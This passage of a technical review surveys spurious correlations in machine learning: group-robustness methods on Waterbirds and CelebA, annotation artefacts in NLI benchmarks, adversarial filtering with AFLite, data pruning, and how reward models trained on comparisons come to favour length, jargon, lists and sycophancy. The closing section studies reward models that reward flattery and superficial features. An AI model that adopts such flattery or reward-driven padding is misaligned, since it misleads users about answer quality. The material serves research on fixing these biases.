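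This happens because training tends to find the solution that requires the least memorising. Suppose that a rule based on the background fits every Waterbirds training image except the 240 in the two small groups, while a rule based on the bird fails on 10% of all images because some birds are hard to make out. Whatever weights the images are given, a large network would then have to memorise 240 images to use the background and about 480 to use the bird.

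Discarding images until the groups are equal in size changes how many images each rule gets wrong. With 56 images from each group, 224 in total, the background rule fails on 112 images and the bird rule on about 22. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded data this way, larger networks did better on the worst group than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the data with weights.

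Going by effective sample size, weighting should have worked better than discarding, since weighting leaves the equivalent of 652 Waterbirds images and discarding leaves only 224. But effective sample size doesn't account for which solution a large network learns.

Simulations support the explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size, large models no longer did worse than small ones on the minority. The simulations assume that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a core feature could instead be reliable but complicated, which might lead to the same outcome for a different reason.

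### The tail of the loss

Wang and colleagues argue that the fading comes from the shape of the loss, not from the size of the model. Cross-entropy has an exponential tail, meaning that the loss on a well-classified example shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. They replaced this with a polynomial tail, in the simplest case

$$\ell(z) = \frac{1}{z^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } z \ge 1.$$

If two examples have margins of 5 and 6, the first has 2.7 times the loss of the second under the exponential tail. Doubling both margins raises the ratio to 7.4. As training continues to increase the margins, the examples nearest the boundary eventually dominate the loss, whatever fixed weights are used. Under the polynomial tail, doubling the margins leaves the ratio unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this tail, the linear classifier that training converges to depends on the weights.

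However, the classical weights may not be the best for this loss. In a simplified setting with $\alpha = 1$ and one class $\tau$ times larger than the other, Wang and colleagues show that a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the smaller class gives low test error. For a tenfold imbalance, that means a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

They also trained networks on 2% of CelebA until the networks fitted every training image. The smallest group had 33 images.

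| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.6% | 43.1% |
| Cross-entropy with balancing weights | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| Polynomial tail with balancing weights to the power 2.5 | 82.4% | 53.3% |
| Cross-entropy with group DRO | 84.8% | 60.4% |
| Polynomial tail with group DRO | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| Cross-entropy on equal groups, after discarding images | 82.3% | 72.1% |

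The first two rows fit the theory exactly, and the polynomial tail restored an effect of the weights. But group DRO helped even with cross-entropy, so these networks had presumably not reached the limit that Zhai and colleagues describe. Discarding data gave the highest worst-group accuracy, although its standard error was 8.6 points. Stopping training early also helped, raising the average accuracy of weighted cross-entropy from 79.3% to 84.9%, more than the polynomial tail achieved without early stopping. The loss tail seems to explain the problem correctly, but changing it is not clearly the best remedy.

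### Balancing classes during fine-tuning

Without group labels, developers often balance only the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, and hope that this helps the small groups too. They can discard examples from the larger class, sample the smaller class more often (upsampling) or give it more weight in the loss (upweighting). LaBonte and colleagues compared the three methods by fine-tuning pretrained models of about 100 million parameters until the training loss was close to zero.

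On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. The same happened on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, where the spurious feature is any mention of groups such as women or Muslims. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. CelebA's training set has only 1,387 images of blond men, and upweighting makes each count 5.7 times as much as an image of someone who is not blond. Over a long training run, the model probably memorises them.

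Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, used group labels to balance all the groups by upsampling and upweighting, but worst-group accuracy again dropped sharply during training on both datasets.

Discarding avoids this repetition but can remove the examples that matter most. Balancing the classes in Waterbirds requires cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113. That leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and their share of the dataset falls from 3.8% to 2.5%. Worst-group accuracy fell as a result. In CelebA, the larger class contains nearly as many men as women, and the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Discarding therefore keeps every blond man and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%. It worked best of the methods tested on that dataset.

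LaBonte and colleagues also tried a mixture, which discards part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one until the classes are balanced. On Waterbirds, the best mixture kept two landbirds for every waterbird before upsampling, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, slightly above the 79.9% from upsampling alone. On CivilComments, a 3:1 mixture was best, with 77.6%. On CelebA, discarding alone was still best, with 74.1%. Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, gave the same result as choosing by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

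With suitable balancing, larger pretrained models did better on small groups. Zhang reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% to 81.1% as the model grew from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters. This differs from the earlier finding that larger models do worse on small groups, which came from networks trained on all the data with reweighting.

### Retraining the last layer

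The grey-background tests described earlier showed that a network can recognise birds well and still rely on the background. Deep feature reweighting uses this by keeping the network frozen except for the last layer, which combines the learned features into a score for each label. It retrains that layer on held-out images with groups of equal size. If this works, the network must already have learned the core features, and the last layer was relying too heavily on the spurious ones.

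Earlier experiments had suggested that retraining helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues first suspected that this was due to how training compresses the features of the training images, but their measurements didn't support this. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

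Automatic feature reweighting works for the same reason, according to Hill and colleagues. It gives more weight to examples that the first model got wrong, which makes the held-out set better balanced without group labels. However, on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with the negation artefact, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

With last-layer retraining, the developer needs group labels only for the held-out set and avoids some of the instability of weighted training. Training the whole network with upweighting did very poorly on CelebA, but retraining the last layer with balanced classes brought worst-group accuracy back to about the best level from full training. The method can't supply a feature that the network never learned. It is also unclear how well the method would correct long-windedness in a language model, whose last layer scores one token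 at a time.

### Larger models and unseen shortcuts

Researchers still use the same benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, among others, with ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. These are small models with a single task, so the results are weak evidence about large models that answer open-ended questions.

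*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. It reports that the size and curation of the training data were the more reliable predictors of robustness to spurious correlations. Curation can introduce shortcuts, but this result suggests it may also help remedy them.

The methods above counter a shortcut that the developer already knows about or can infer from errors. Yang and colleagues' SpuriVerse benchmark tests whether training a model against some shortcuts also protects it against others. To build it, they started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a spurious feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each error, an image generator produced ten pictures with the feature and ten without.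 Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases where removing the feature raised at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the original 124 questions, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to selecting questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. All of the models are now old. Telling a model to watch for spurious features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9%.

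Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others that the training data did not include.

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen shortcuts, Llama-3.2-11B | Unseen shortcuts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
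| Original shortcut questions | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with the spurious feature | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training against known shortcuts therefore transfers to unseen ones. The test covered only about 25 shortcuts, but gains of around 40 points are too large to be noise. The training also lowered scores on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain.

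Yang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on shortcuts for some of their usual performance. Another possible explanation is that the models overcorrected and learned a new shortcut. Because the spurious feature points to a wrong answer in every generated image, a model could learn to reject whatever answer the most prominent object suggests. That rule would work on unseen shortcuts but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching images without the spurious feature would help separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should still do well on them.

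## Benchmark artefacts and the attempt to filter them out

The shortcut in Waterbirds is deliberate, but most artefacts enter a dataset unnoticed. Researchers have studied this most closely in natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

### Guessing the label from half the input

The best-known datasets for this task are SNLI and MultiNLI. To create them, crowdworkers read a sentence (the premise) and wrote three more (the hypotheses): one that had to be true given the premise, labelled "entailment"; one that might be true, labelled "neutral"; and one that had to be false, labelled "contradiction".

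A hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal its label, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

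The clues came from the workers' habits. A quick way to write an entailed sentence is to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, workers often added a purpose or a detail missing from the premise. For contradictions, they used the negation words already mentioned, or words like "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

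This partial-input test shows that the artefacts are present, but a model that also receives the premise might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test set into examples their partial-input classifier got right and examples it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the model used the artefacts, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

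Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may share writing patterns that people don't.

One remedy is to give less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model can easily classify. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing this weighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence about whether the weighting stops a model from using the shortcut of predicting the label from the hypothesis alone, because SNLI's test examples contain the same artefacts. A better test would use examples on which the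 shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Constructed counterexamples

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a test, called HANS. It targets three rules that a model could learn from MultiNLI. The broadest is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. The other two are special cases, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples fit the broadest rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle those with a second shortcut and still keep the broadest rule.

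HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Where the rules failed, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT was wrong every time the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

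Crowdworkers were right 76% of the time and linguists 97%, so the sentences weren't impossibly hard. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether or not the rules gave the right answer. BERT also seems to have encoded the relevant grammar, because the same model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. As in the grey-background tests on Waterbirds, the model had encoded useful information that training did little to make it use.

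Adding 30,000 new HANS-style examples to the training set, an increase of about 8%, fixed most of the errors and left BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI about the same. But when McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added data, the results were mixed. When all the added passive examples were non-entailment, BERT got every passive example of entailment wrong. It had probably replaced the old shortcut with a new one, predicting non-entailment whenever the premise was passive.

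### Multiple-choice questions without the question

A similar partial-input test for multiple-choice benchmarks shows a model only the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites accuracies of up to 70% on HellaSwag, where each question has four options and random guessing would give 25%. In the paper's own test, a model scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, where guessing would give 10%. The growing use of language models to write wrong options seems to make the problem worse.

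A model that scores well when shown only the answer options isn't always using a shortcut. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that reason before answering. Some models worked out what the missing question probably was and then answered it, which takes real knowledge. Others used shallow tricks, such as picking the option that didn't resemble the rest. In one such case, the models no longer succeeded after the options were rewritten to be more alike.

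*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, shows three language models only the answer options, takes a majority vote, and also considers how the models reached their answers. Models were much more accurate on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on questions flagged as having shortcuts. So a model that can exploit a shortcut when it sees only the options may not rely on it when it sees the whole question.

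Changing the scoring helps only partly. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) discusses subtracting points for wrong answers, among other methods. With four options and a penalty of a third of a point, random guessing scores zero on average. But a model that gets 70% right through artefacts would still score 0.6 points per question, so the penalty reduces the gain from blind guessing much more than the gain from guessing based on artefacts.

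The position of the right answer can also be an artefact. If the third option is correct 40% of the time, a model that always chooses it scores 40%. Shuffling the options removes this artefact but not those in the wording, which move with the options.

Artefacts could also spread from a benchmark into training data. If a developer used benchmark questions as the reference collection for a quality classifier, it would favour text that shares the question writers' habits as well as their subject matter. A model trained on the selected text might then improve more on the benchmark than at the task itself. Testing the model on the same questions in a different format would help measure the difference.

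### Adversarial filtering, step by step

People can remove only the artefacts they notice, so *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that finds them automatically. The algorithm was needed for a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. The original challenge has 273 problems about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Each problem has a twin of this kind, so most of the words appear equally often with both answers.

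Models had reached about 90% on a variant of the challenge, and Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that artefacts were helping. They had crowdworkers write 77,000 new problems, and other workers approved 53,000 of them. AFLite then worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 6,000 of the problems and discard those. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
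2. Train a simple linear classifier on 10,000 randomly chosen problems to predict the right answer from the numbers. Test it on the rest. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
3. Score each problem by how often the classifiers got it right when they hadn't trained on it.
4. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining problems, until fewer than 500 reach the threshold or fewer than 10,000 problems are left.

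In the first round, a typical problem is in the test portion of about 50 of the 64 splits. If the classifiers answer it correctly in 45 of those, its score is 0.9 and AFLite is likely to remove it. Repeating the process matters because removing one pattern changes what the next classifiers can learn.

AFLite kept 12,282 problems. Some of those it removed had a pattern that counting words would not reveal. In one, a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so matching them gives the answer, "the balls".

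RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test problems, and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa needed about 41,000 training problems to reach its score, including those AFLite had removed. When it trained on only the 9,248 filtered training problems, it did no better than chance, but it scored 74.7% after training on about 10,000 problems from the larger set. AFLite had therefore probably removed useful training examples along with the artefacts.

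### Accuracy before and after

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to existing datasets, so results can be compared before and after filtering. On SNLI they kept 92,000 of the 550,000 training examples and filtered the evaluation examples too. They also trained on a random subset of the same size, to separate the effect of filtering from that of having less data.

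| | Original SNLI | Random training subset | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Most of RoBERTa's 30-point fall came from the filtering, since losing five sixths of the training data lowered its accuracy by only about 4 points. RoBERTa's accuracy also fell from over 90% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and to 77.7% on QNLI, a question-answering dataset. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the best image classifier's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%.

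Lower scores show that the remaining examples are harder, but not that AFLite removed artefacts in particular. HANS gives better evidence. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI and tested it on the HANS sentence pairs where the three rules fail.

| Training data | Word-overlap rule | Unbroken-stretch rule | Grammatical-unit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 examples | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
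| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The filtered data gave better results than three times as much unfiltered data, although the last figure varied a lot between runs. On questions requiring world knowledge, however, the random subset did better than the filtered one. On a set of unusual photographs, a classifier trained on filtered ImageNet scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random subset of the same size and 20.6% for the full data. Filtering therefore helped on these photographs when the amount of training data was fixed, but not enough to make up for the images it removed.

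### What a filter of this kind gets wrong

AFLite selects examples that are hard for one particular model. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and share 10 of their 20 errors. On a test made only of the first model's errors, the first model would score 0% and the second 50%. A test made only of the second model's errors would reverse the scores, although both models are equally accurate on the full 100 questions.

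AFLite is less extreme because it uses weak classifiers, but *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of effect after filtering the evaluation sets of four tasks with 18 different models. Models did especially badly on sets filtered with the same pretrained model that they were based on. The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90%. When scores are this close together, a few examples can change the ranking, much as three problems on AIME separated iw-SFT from SFT.

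Another objection is that easy examples can be valid. A dog is an animal, and a model that correctly labels a pair based on that fact may have understood it. The simple classifiers in AFLite also work from numbers that a much stronger model produced, so an example may be predictable because the stronger model has already solved it properly. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite keeps a disproportionate share of the examples on which annotators disagreed. This fits the 10-point fall in human accuracy on SNLI. Some of those examples may be mislabelled and others may be open to more than one reading, so accuracy alone is a poor way to compare models on them.

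Filtering can also leave artefacts behind or create new ones. RoBERTa given only the hypothesis still scored 48.5% on filtered SNLI, well above the third expected from guessing. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that removing the contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes and make it a clue for those. A similar problem arises in WinoGrande when AFLite removes only one of two twins, because the remaining twin's words then appear with only one answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the problems have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half.

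Models soon scored well on the filtered benchmarks. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, list several that went from difficult to nearly solved within a year or two. Scores rose from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande and from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag, which was made with a related filter. They describe this as an arms race in which stronger filters lead to models that find subtler correlations. Some of the improvement may have been real progress, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. However, models later scored up to 70% on HellaSwag without seeing the question, which suggests that the filter had left many artefacts in the data.

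### Would perfect balance help?

If filters keep missing artefacts, one could try to remove every correlation between a simple feature and the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that all such correlations are spurious in language understanding tasks. Even the word "amazing" doesn't guarantee that a film review is positive, since the review might say "not amazing" or be sarcastic. They define a competency problem as one where no single feature is informative about the label. With two labels, this means $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$.

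Real datasets drift away from this condition easily. Suppose that people collecting reviews reject a negative one containing "amazing" with probability $r$ and keep all the positive ones. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" becomes

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This is the acceptance-rate calculation for a quality filter, with rates of 1 and $1-r$. If $r$ is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce it, but does make it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use the test statistic

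$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $p_0$ the share expected without bias, and $n$ the number of times the word occurs. At 52.6%, $z$ is about 0.5 after 100 occurrences and 5.3 after 10,000. The threshold for SNLI is about 5, because the test covers 28,000 words at once.

Many common words in SNLI exceed the threshold, even "for" and "to". Models seem to pick up these weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI, and its average probability for "contradiction" was 12.5 points higher for the words most associated with that label than for the words least associated with it. One-word inputs are very unnatural, though, so the effect could be different in full sentences.

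They also studied repairing datasets by having people make small edits to examples and relabel them. Under strong assumptions, the edited examples are free of single-word artefacts if the edits change the label half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label at a median rate of 43% across words, and most of the correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as the originals.

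Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing single words doesn't go far enough, and that going further destroys what the model should learn. For example, a training set might contain four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the four pairs without understanding them, and it would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove that shortcut, but would leave nothing to learn from these examples. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the labels.

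Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a story should assume the recipient is happy. Balancing the data to eliminate this correlation would remove a sensible default along with the mistakes it sometimes causes. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use as defaults.

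One reply is to treat features differently depending on how they relate to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from those that affect it but don't determine it alone. "Cat" is irrelevant to whether two sentences contradict each other, so changing it to another animal in both sentences shouldn't change the prediction. Adding "not" often should change it, so training a model to ignore negation would make the model worse. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) uses a toy example to show that making a feature uninformative about the label doesn't guarantee that predictions will be unaffected by it, or vice versa.

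The case against full balancing is convincing, but breaking one known correlation does not require balancing every combination of words. McCoy and colleagues' added examples broke one without lowering BERT's ordinary accuracy. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations. They suggest adding richer contexts such as negation and sarcasm to the data, letting models decline to answer when the input is ambiguous, and using far fewer fine-tuning examples. Using fewer examples avoids the artefacts in large fine-tuning sets but does not remove those a model has already learned in pretraining.

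### Removing a few hard examples

AFLite removes the easiest examples, but Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found cases where removing some of the hardest works better. They drew a line through 100 training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. Those images were 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. They then added the same line to every test image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

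The network made almost no such mistakes when the 100 images were easy for it without the line, but it misclassified nearly the whole second class when they were the hardest images. This is probably because a network can fit an easy image by its real content and so gains little from the line, whereas for a hard image the line may be the simplest way to lower the loss.

The same thing happened with a less artificial feature. In a version of CelebA where 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, a network learned to associate glasses with men. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved its accuracy on women with glasses, but removing the easiest 97% didn't help.

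A developer may not know which images contain the spurious feature. In the glasses example, such images were spread evenly from easy to hard, so removing a small share of the hardest images in each class also removed the harmful ones. This method needs no group labels. When the correlation is strong, as in Waterbirds, the background makes most matching images easy, so the hardest images are mainly exceptions such as waterbirds on land. Removing those would strengthen the shortcut. For such datasets, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels and removed hard examples only from the groups that fit the shortcut.

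| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Pruning | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

Some of the gain on Waterbirds may have come from rebalancing, because the pruning also made the two classes equal in size and shrank the groups that fit the shortcut. The experiments with lines and glasses are better evidence that a few hard examples cause most of a model's reliance on a shortcut. They also explain why AFLite and this method can both work, even though AFLite removes easy examples and this method removes hard ones. The examples from which a model learns a shortcut look easy when the shortcut is strong, but are among the hard ones when it is weak, because difficulty then depends mostly on an example's core features.

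Other methods directly estimate each example's influence on the trained model. *Better than Balancing* uses these estimates to find the examples that contribute most to a shortcut, and reports that removing them efficiently reduces the model's reliance on it. Removal should probably happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks for 70 epochs on data with a rare spurious pattern, then for 70 more without the examples that contained it. The networks still relied on the pattern about as much as before.

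Developers more often prune data to save computing power. They may select a coreset, a small subset meant to represent the whole dataset, or drop the examples that seem least informative. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) present what they call the first systematic study of how such pruning affects bias in classifiers. They found that existing pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers. They studied bias between classes, so their results don't directly show what happens to groups defined by a spurious feature.

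The effect of filtering on minority groups should depend on which examples the algorithm keeps. A random tenth of Waterbirds would contain five or six of the 56 waterbirds on land, the same share as before but very few to learn from. An algorithm that selects typical images might keep none of them, while one that selects difficult images might keep nearly all. Before training on the subset, a developer with group labels can count how many examples of each group remain.

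## Superficial preferences in comparison data

Developers often fine-tune language models on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The chosen answers can differ from the rejected ones in ways unrelated to quality. These differences are often slight, but training a model to earn a high reward can turn them into strong tendencies.

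### From choices to rewards

A reward model trained on such comparisons gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is the probability that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 62% when $y_1$ scores 0.5 higher, and 88% when it scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people choose a list over equally good prose 62% of the time, the best-fitting scores give lists a bonus of about 0.5, regardless of why people chose them.

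The usual objective in reinforcement learning combines these scores with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

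If lists get a bonus of 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148.

| Lists from the starting model | Lists at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 99.3% |

People preferred lists in 62% of comparisons, and the model trained on their choices writes almost nothing else. The formula for the optimum resembles the one for repeated importance weighting. If the reward were the logarithm of a filter's acceptance rate $a(y)$, the optimum would be proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,a(y)^{1/\beta}$, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 would match ten rounds of idealised iw-SFT.

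The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every score would leave the reward model's ranking of every pair of answers unchanged, but it has the same effect as halving $\beta$ and would multiply the odds of a list by about 22,000 instead of 148. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same kind of optimum.

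### Five features tested separately

In real comparisons, length, format and tone vary together, so a preference for one can look like a preference for another. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to weaken it. The two rewrites formed a pair that differed mainly in that feature.

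Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For vagueness, the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions needed expertise. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs. They scored the longer text higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the text with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "miscalibration" for the rate at which models disagree with the human majority. Across all five features, this rate was 39.4% for the reward models and other language models acting as judges, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

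On these pairs, people were slightly less likely to choose a response the more strongly it showed a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The training data is part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. If nothing else differed, that rate would correspond to a bonus of 0.64 for structure under the Bradley–Terry formula. For jargon, the rate was 54.4%.

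Jargon and structure are different cases. Annotators chose the answer with jargon slightly more often than not in the training data, but people rarely chose it when little else differed. Jargon is therefore a spurious feature. In the training data, it probably accompanied something people did value, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. People chose answers with lists about as often as the reward models scored them higher, even when the content stayed the same. The reward models had learned that preference fairly accurately, though it may not be a good one to train on.

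To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They trained on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and added some ordinary comparisons for the structure and jargon features. This reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

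| Feature | Change in preference for it, points | Change in miscalibration, points | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. In the new pairs, the feature always appears in the rejected answer, so the reward model learns to give it lower scores everywhere. That helps if the model favored the feature more than people did. The reward models' preferences for sycophancy and structure were already at or below people's, and pushing them lower may have increased the disagreement with people. The passive sentences that McCoy and colleagues added had a similar side effect on BERT.

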